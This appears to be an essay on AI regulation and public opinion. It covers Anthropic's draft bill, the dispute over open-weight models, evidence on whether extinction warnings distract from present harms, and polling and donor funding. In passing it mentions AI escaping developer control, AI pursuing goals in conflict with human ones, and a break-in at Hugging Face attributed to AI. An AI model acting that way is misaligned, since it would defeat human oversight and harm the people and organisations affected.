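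In June Amodei had wanted the government to be able to stop a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas. Under the draft, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, which left out automated AI research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which could halt the model for 45 days. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

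Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Some safety advocates were "viscerally angry", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised changes.

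Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, publicly defended the draft. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June proposals written as a bill, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. States would have kept their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and people could still have sued AI companies under state law. He conceded that the wording on preemption needed work.

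Cimino had compared the court procedure with emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that some AI disasters can't be undone, so the government should take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about it.

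This draft is the strongest evidence against taking Anthropic's public position at face value, but it is poor evidence of regulatory capture. A high bar for blocking a model helps every frontier company, including Anthropic's competitors, and does nothing to keep newcomers out. Sacks did read the draft as an attack on start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The safety advocates complained that it required too little of the largest companies, and the published terms support their complaint better than his.

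By 30 November Amodei had moved closer to his critics' position. He wrote in a published essay that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed strongly with him on both preemption and liability. The essay was stricter than the text Anthropic had circulated privately. The company's lobbyists may have been asking for less than its chief executive wanted, or public anger may have pushed the company into a better position.

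### Open-weight models

Rules about dangerous models are harder on developers who publish their models' weights. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so regulators would have to rely on blocking it beforehand. An open-weight developer could therefore be kept from releasing its model even if the law never mentioned open weights.

Fear of such rules led to an open letter on 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft organised it, and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes its argument that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories also had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them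 computers.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, where Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Nothing in its record on the bills above contradicts him. He cautiously supported SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Legislators had heard objections from open-source developers before settling on that limit. But he has been hostile to the most powerful open models. In 2023 he told the Senate that building ever larger ones was a dangerous path, and in July he again warned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. The computing threshold he proposes would apply to both open and closed models, so in practice it could stop an open release that failed the tests.

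His commercial interest is much plainer in the dispute over *distillation*, the practice of training one model on the answers of another. It lets a competitor copy some of an expensive model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The letter's signatories defended it as a common and legitimate technique, while Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Less distillation would directly protect Anthropic's revenue. There is a real safety argument for a crackdown, since it could keep dangerous abilities from spreading to models without safeguards, but it would also hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors and cost Anthropic nothing. The same is true of export controls on chips, which hold back the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. These controls also reduce Nvidia's sales, so Huang has a commercial interest in opposing them.

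### Lunch at the White House

On the morning of 29 September 2026, President Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. He then hosted a lunch for the heads of the largest American technology companies, including Amodei, Musk, Bezos, Nadella, Zuckerberg, Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google. Afterwards he announced that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord, which would include internal and external reviews of the technology. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters (Kinnard 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*).

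Before the lunch, the executives were divided over Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Altman and Musk supported and Huang and Zuckerberg did not. Demis Hassabis said the plan's direction was correct but parts of it needed more thought. Nadella backed independent evaluators but insisted that a handful of companies should not control AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that before the lunch Trump had also rejected calls for "guardrails".

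The accord gave Huang and Zuckerberg most of what they wanted, since it left each company in charge of its own conduct. Amodei got a public endorsement of something like his embedded evaluators, but without the legal force he had asked governments to provide. Karpf had warned less than two weeks earlier that the plan would end in self-regulation, and for the time being it did. But it was the president who ruled out binding limits, and Amodei asked for them again in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which may give the companies a better chance of getting the laws they have said they want.

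### Capture, advocacy or resistance

The large AI companies' record fits resistance to binding rules better than it fits regulatory capture. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against state regulation, and Meta refused even Europe's voluntary code. OpenAI talked about licences in 2023, but it worked to soften the AI Act, opposed SB 1047 and sought relief from state laws. The large companies tried to stop or weaken most of the state and federal measures in the table, none of which would have placed its main burden on small developers.

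Anthropic is the exception, and the capture argument was mostly about it. Its record is mixed. It opposed the ten-year ban on state laws and has asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. These positions are hard to explain as attempts to weaken regulation, and neither keeps start-ups out. But Anthropic supported SB 1047 late and after concessions, it found SB 53 easy to comply with, and its draft bill would have made the government's new power hard to use. The most likely explanation is that Amodei wants binding rules, and that Anthropic, like any other company, tries to make them easy on itself when it works on the wording.

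Sacks and LeCun were right to look for self-interest in what Anthropic asks of governments, but they looked mainly at the wrong rules. Safety laws with a $500 million exemption don't protect Anthropic from start-ups. Lawmakers should be most sceptical of its requests for restrictions on distillation and on chip sales to China, which would protect it from cheaper rivals, even if the dangers behind those requests are real.

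## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

Catastrophe warnings could benefit an AI company even without leading to favourable laws, if they led people to neglect the harm its products already do. Critics such as Hanna, Bender and Kayser-Bril usually present this distraction hypothesis as one claim, but it contains two. The first is that individuals may care less about biased hiring software once they hear that AI could kill everyone. The second is that newspapers, legislatures and funders may give present harms less attention.

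Extinction warnings could draw institutions' attention away from present harms without doing the same to individuals, or the reverse. For example, voters might worry about wrongful arrests as much as ever while a legislative committee holds a hearing on rogue AI instead of one on those arrests. Researchers have tested the effect on individuals fairly well. There is much less evidence about institutions, because hardly anyone has counted articles, bills or grants by type of risk over several years.

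### What readers of extinction headlines think about present harms

The best evidence on individuals comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

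Some participants read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing quality would not differ between topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they said how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

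The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows the effects on the same readers' ratings of immediate risks. Its intervals are approximate, calculated from the published effects and P-values.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Approximate 95% interval |
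|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31, or narrower |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13, or narrower |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

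Six of the seven estimates are positive, whereas distraction would make them negative. But most of the increases are weak evidence too. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, only the February increase remained statistically significant.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that favours the critics. Its corrected P-value was 0.051, just above the customary threshold of 0.05, so it deserves some weight. Perhaps bias and job losses seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the fall did not recur in the larger June experiment, and the average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

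### What a null result can exclude

A failure to find a drop doesn't prove that there was none. Suppose researchers compare two groups of 1,000 people and find exactly the same average concern about present harms. Another 2,000 people would have given slightly different averages. The 95 per cent margin of error for a difference between two means is

1.96 × √(σ²/*n* + σ²/*n*),

where *n* is the number of people in each group and σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. With 1,000 people per group the margin is 1.96 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers can rule out a drop larger than that, but a smaller one could have escaped them.

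A drop of 0.09 standard deviations is small, but it could still decide a close vote. If half the control group were worried enough about biased software to support a law against it, about 46 per cent of the people who had read about extinction would be. To reduce the margin to 0.03, the researchers would need nine times as many participants.

The real experiments similarly do not rule out an effect. The June results are compatible with a fall of nearly 0.2 points on the ten-point scale in how likely or how serious people think present harms are.

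The experiments also lasted a few minutes, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. A tiny effect could build up with repetition, or it could fade by the next morning, as the effects of a single news story often do. Participants had also lived through 2023, when the extinction statement was news around the world. If that coverage had already distracted people, including the control group, five more headlines might have changed little. But participants in every group still rated AI as more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely. If the 2023 coverage had thoroughly distracted the public, participants would presumably not have answered that way in 2024.

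In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that the experiments showed people can discuss long-term risks without automatically becoming less alert to present ones. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concluded from the same experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong even for individuals, and the experiments did not test institutions.

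Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act on AI, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. If they are right, campaigners are wasting effort on these warnings, but it's hard to see how a message that moves so few people could have drawn the public away from other causes.

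### How much room newspapers give each danger

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) is the broadest count of press coverage. The study collected English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find and sort articles that reported a negative effect of AI. This produced 16,312 articles from 157 news sites in 27 countries.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
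|---|---|
| Societal (such as job losses, deception and election interference) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy, discrimination and copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as harm to mental health and over-reliance) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as child abuse material and sexual deepfakes) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had displaced one about another danger, the other dangers would have had only about 8 per cent more coverage without those articles. The true loss was probably smaller, since some of those articles also covered present harms. But the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a short, little-read item, and stories about extinction are better suited to the front page than stories about loan decisions.

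Marx and Bender both say that the public overlooks the damage AI does to the environment. Newspaper coverage supports this complaint, since newspapers mentioned environmental damage about a quarter as often as extinction. But coverage of extinction is unlikely to have displaced coverage of the environment, because job losses and deception took up much more space than either.

These figures are rough because GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of a test sample into a plainly wrong category and the researchers could collect only free articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which draws on the same news database for six countries, also shows that a category can include stories the critics did not have in mind. In the United States, 36 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets reported discrimination or toxic content, compared with 25 per cent from left-wing ones. The left-wing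 examples include mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. The right-wing examples include complaints that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour.

The hypothesis is about change, but neither count follows coverage from year to year. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a small Swedish study, does. For the study, three academics read 74 opinion articles about AI that leading newspapers had published up to October 2023. They judged 31 to be mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential risks, and 32 about no risk in particular. Articles about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but those about short-term risks increased more.

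One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in the sample whose title means "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", and her colleagues classified it. The results suggest that, in Sweden at least, present harms were getting more space than long-term risk. With so few articles, though, one author can change the results, and a single mathematician wrote four of the eleven about long-term risk.

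Product news seems more likely than extinction warnings to crowd out coverage of present harms. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60 per cent of British articles on AI were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources in those articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Newspapers were therefore already giving companies' good news a lot of space five years before the extinction statement, when few executives were warning of catastrophe.

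### What lawmakers and officials discuss

American state governments seem to have given the warnings little attention. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with the ones in 65 research documents. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of the state reports and 70 per cent of the research documents. AI that pursues its own goals, or goals in conflict with human ones, appeared in 48 per cent of the research documents and in none of the state reports.

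Optimism about AI did overshadow present harms in these reports. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how deeply each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in areas such as health and education, and benefits scored consistently higher. In agriculture, the committees found benefits and mentioned no risks. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, and senators largely accepted their broad claims about what AI would one day do for people. On this account, industry helped push present harms aside through promises of future benefits rather than warnings of extinction.

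State committees are a weak test, however, because they mostly study how a state might use AI in its own offices, schools and hospitals, and could do little about a rogue superintelligence. Extinction got far more attention at the summit the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A few months later, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it would not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which recounts this, objects that the usual lists of immediate harms also overlook much of what happens in poorer countries, such as the misinformation campaigns that troubled Kenya before there were chatbots.

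Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, look for the influence of extinction fears in policy. They compare a text by MIRI, which expects superintelligence to wipe people out, with Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of DAIR. They find that each treats AI's future as nearly settled unless people adopt its remedy: a global halt for MIRI, free markets for Andreessen and community control for DAIR. They point to traces of the same thinking in several governments' policies, and worry that such stories narrow the choices governments consider.

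Oldenburg and Papyshev use one text per camp, which can't represent a whole movement, and they say they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers. Their American example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is also ambiguous. The order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and they argue that defining risk by computing power sidelines harm to workers and the economy. But it also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and replaced it with an order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. This removed the protections against present harms along with the rules on the most powerful models, for the sake of faster growth.

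The critics have a better example in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Oldenburg and Papyshev count bias among its subjects. The change is close to what the distraction hypothesis predicts, since an official body dropped one of the critics' main concerns in favour of graver dangers. Yet the government's list of serious risks included fraud and child sexual abuse, which already harm people, as well as biological weapons.

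Migineishvili and colleagues cite a rise from one state law on AI in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, but that total isn't divided by type of risk, so it doesn't show whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. California at least shows that one legislature can address both catastrophic risks and present harms. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53 on catastrophic risks, Governor Newsom signed a law requiring companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

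The evidence on funding is the weakest, because there are only announcements and no good year-by-year count of grants by type of risk. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest, including the protection of workers and democratic rights. In October 2025 a group of foundations promised another $500 million over five years for similar purposes. So funding for present concerns continued, though it might have grown faster without competition from extinction risk.

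### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the argument in newspapers, interviews and blogs, where they rarely spell out every step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to do it for them. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their version is a fair summary of what critics say:

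1. Talk of existential risk has four effects.
   - It increases hype and investment.
   - Technology executives come to dominate discussions of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of AI today.

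It follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment soared, with funding for generative AI reaching $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they see no evidence that fear caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have both excited investors and alarmed researchers. They add that investment need not distract from present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them.

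They also accept that executives are prominent in debates on AI policy, but reply that executives dominate policy in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down risks. The White House lunch of September 2026 supports them. Huang and Zuckerberg, who dismiss the fear or the need for a slowdown, attended along with Amodei, so companies were evidently invited because of their size.

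Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies consistently steer the debate away from present harms. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and Google withdrew the feature for further tests. Such an incident would have made it hard for a company to talk only about the distant future. They concede that a company could cause some distraction if it spoke only about abstract future systems and explicitly played down present harms.

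Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophes. That evidence is weaker now, because California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk, and by the autumn of 2026 Congress was discussing several bills on the subject. The fourth effect is therefore more plausible than when they wrote, although by 2026 the bills were partly a response to something AI had already done at Hugging Face.

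Their main objection to the second premise is that attention is "not always zero-sum", because worry about extinction may lead people to look at many ways AI could go wrong. They cite evidence that Google searches about AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as the extinction debate took off in 2023. But they allow that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, while someone worried about a power-seeking machine may think this useless and want the developers to spend their time on something else.

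Critics have a good answer to much of this. They don't need all four effects, because any one of them could distract a legislature. They also haven't claimed that extinction drives out every other subject, so some distraction is enough for their argument. Their best point is that attention to present harms might have grown more without the warnings. Attention to everything connected with AI grew after ChatGPT, so if attention to bias doubled, it might otherwise have tripled. A rise in Google searches doesn't rule that out.

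This rejoinder reconciles the hypothesis with the evidence against it, but makes the hypothesis very hard to test. A critic who relies on it needs evidence of what would have happened without the warnings, perhaps from comparing similar parliaments that did and did not discuss extinction. Until someone produces that evidence, the claim that extinction warnings distract institutions remains a reasonable suspicion with one fairly good British example.

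### Is attention a fixed sum?

Extinction warnings and present harms compete for some kinds of attention. A committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a doctoral student who chooses to study deceptive AI can't also spend those years on hiring software. But total attention to AI can grow by drawing attention from other subjects, and present harms may then get more attention even as their share of it falls.

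Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a week about the dangers of AI, five about extinction and 95 about present harms. After a dramatic warning, extinction's share rises to 15 per cent. If the total stays at 100, articles on present harms fall to 85. If the warning also makes editors more interested in AI and the total rises to 120, articles on present harms rise to 102. The total has to grow by about 12 per cent to keep them at 95. Nobody knows whether the real warnings increased total coverage enough to prevent a fall, because the release of ChatGPT and the growth of AI itself were increasing coverage at the same time.

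Work on extinction risk and work on present harms compete less for money than for time at hearings, because they have different donors. The foundations that gave DAIR its first $3.7 million in 2021 included Ford and MacArthur, which are not the main supporters of the AI safety movement. If Dustin Moskovitz stopped funding research on rogue AI, he would not necessarily fund work on biased lending instead.

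Even if the total amount of attention is fixed, calling extinction warnings a "distraction" assumes that extinction deserves less of it. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price replied that the editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety, which he states in *Big bang, low bar* (2024): the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

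Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. About one commercial flight in ten million has a serious accident. Price argues that a danger to the whole species should be at least that unlikely before anyone dismisses it. By this standard, people who want to set the subject aside must show that the risk is that low, and an estimate of 5 per cent is far above the limit.

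An obvious problem with Price's rule is that anyone could use it to demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that those probabilities are too unreliable to use. The rule also implies only that a government shouldn't ignore the risk of extinction. It doesn't settle how many hearings the subject deserves, and harms like wrongful arrest are certain, which is a reason to give them attention. Price would rather not choose, and thinks limited resources are a reason for the two groups of researchers to work together.

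### Rules that could serve both concerns

The conflict would matter less if the same measures reduced both kinds of danger. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that they often would, because present harms can make later catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, AI-generated misinformation that destroys trust in health officials would make an engineered pandemic deadlier, so people who fear extinction have a reason to care about misinformation. The argument works less well for other harms. A man arrested because of faulty software deserves a remedy whether or not his arrest affects humanity's survival.

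Liability addresses the widest range of harms. If developers have to pay for the harm their models do, they have a reason to prevent both a biased hiring decision and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A court doesn't need to decide in advance which danger is more important. But liability works best for moderate harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra, and no one would survive an extinction to sue. People who fear catastrophe therefore also want rules that apply before a model is released.

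An audit requirement is such a rule, and the same outside evaluators could in principle test for both kinds of danger, but the tests have little in common. To check a hiring program for bias, an auditor compares its decisions about thousands of similar applicants. To find out whether a model can break into computers, the auditor has to let it try in a sealed environment. An audit law written for only one danger will probably fail to cover the other.

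Laws that apply only above a threshold of computing power do little about present harms. Training a facial recognition program that leads to wrongful arrests may take a tiny fraction of the 10²⁶ operations that bring a developer under SB 53. The European Union's AI Act addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks by regulating some systems according to their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and the most powerful general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

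The two concerns can also conflict within a single bill. The Obernolte and Trahan draft, for example, would have given up state protections in exchange for audits of frontier developers. Unions and consumer groups objected, but a legislator who cared only about catastrophe might have accepted the exchange. Amodei's November proposal would mostly avoid the conflict because it would let states keep stricter rules in most areas.

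## What the public believes and who pays to persuade it

Laws on AI need public support, whether they deal with biased hiring software or with rogue agents. Both people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who want the industry left alone pay to win that support, and both have spent more on reaching ordinary voters since 2025.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, and 26 per cent shared the critics' suspicion that these leaders were marketing their products, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

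People can believe a chief executive's warnings without trusting him. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 per cent wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down. If the companies meant their warnings to make them popular, they have not succeeded.

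But an unpopular company can still sell its product. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT in February 2026. In surveys with slightly different wording, 34 per cent had ever used it a year earlier and 18 per cent in July 2023. The polling firm YouGov found that 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. This is what we would expect if the sales argument were right, since someone who thinks AI is powerful has a reason both to use it and to fear it. But it doesn't show that the companies' warnings caused either the fear or the use, because heavy users also read more about AI and see for themselves what it can do.

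### More worried than the experts

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults from Pew's panel. Forty per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one. When asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 63 per cent said too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Pew recruits its panel at random from home addresses, but after refusals and dropouts, only about 3 per cent of the people it set out to reach completed this survey. Weighting the answers by age, education and party partly corrects for this.

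An earlier Pew study, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), is evidence that the public did not simply absorb its pessimism about AI from experts. It surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, both in the second half of 2024.

| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
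| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts included people who study business, policy and ethics, and the figures describe only those who replied. An expert can also be excited about AI in daily life and still give extinction a 10 per cent chance, as many surveyed researchers do. The public and the experts differed most over whether AI would benefit them and hardly at all over bias and false information. Among the experts, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in business.

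Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. News of the extinction statement and of ChatGPT had reached South Korea too, so something besides the warnings must explain why Americans are more worried than South Koreans.

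### How the question shapes the answer

The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment* reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, surveyed 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

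This finding is more credible because it is awkward for a movement that has spent years warning of extinction. But it suits Seismic, which offers campaigners a different message. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. In Seismic's announcement, its founder, Sander Volten, says people care about AI because they have begun to understand that it will affect their families, relationships, jobs and mental health.

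Yet 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with Seismic's results because Seismic made respondents weigh dangers against each other. Quinnipiac asked about one danger on its own, so people could say they were "somewhat concerned" without ranking it above any other.

Other pollsters have used formats between these two. Politico gave respondents a scale, on which 17 per cent called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reached its majority by including the last group, but people without a firm opinion also tend to choose "moderate". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered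 voters in May and June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents an open question about the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were named by 29 per cent, and robots or science fiction by 8 per cent, some of whom cited *The Terminator*. When Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans to explain in their own words why they thought AI was unsafe, they mostly wrote about wrong information, malicious users and weak regulation.

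| Form of the question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Very or somewhat | 73% |
| How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? (Politico, in The Express Tribune) | Moderate or greater | 63% |
| Which worries you more, autonomous AI agents or people who misuse AI? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | AI agents | 33% |
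| Is it likely that AI will cause human extinction? (Jain) | Likely | 27% |
| What AI comes to mind first? (Gottfried and colleagues) | Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| What are your top two issues? (Jain) | AI | 6% |

The form of the question doesn't account for the whole gap, because the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings came after Jain's poll and before the two that gave the highest figures. But it mattered in 2023 too, since people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence that a pollster shows them. When pollsters showed Americans the extinction statement itself that year, 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. When they asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, about 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

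The same thing happens when pollsters ask about remedies. Politico offered a choice between pausing AI and continuing to build it, and 48 per cent chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options in the same month. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

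Campaigners on either side can quote a respectable poll, because even general approval of AI depends on the answer choices offered. Fortune (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, 26 per cent of registered voters told NBC News they had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that in July the polling company HarrisX found 56 per cent favourable and 36 per cent unfavourable. More than a quarter of NBC's voters took neither side, compared with 8 per cent of HarrisX's.

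### Donors, fellowships and paid videos

For about a decade, donors to the AI safety movement tried mainly to persuade elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer puts their spending on nonprofits and grants at hundreds of millions of dollars. That spending helped supply staff for AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

The largest of these donors is Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

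Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI policy in federal agencies and congressional offices, including those of senators drafting AI legislation. Critics told Politico that this funding might lead the fellows to steer Congress towards focusing on distant dangers and requiring licences that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon denied that it was promoting a policy agenda. In December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

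Outside donors have long funded congressional staff, and AI companies did so too. Politico found that same winter that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A senator could have had one aide paid by a donor who feared AI and another by AI companies.

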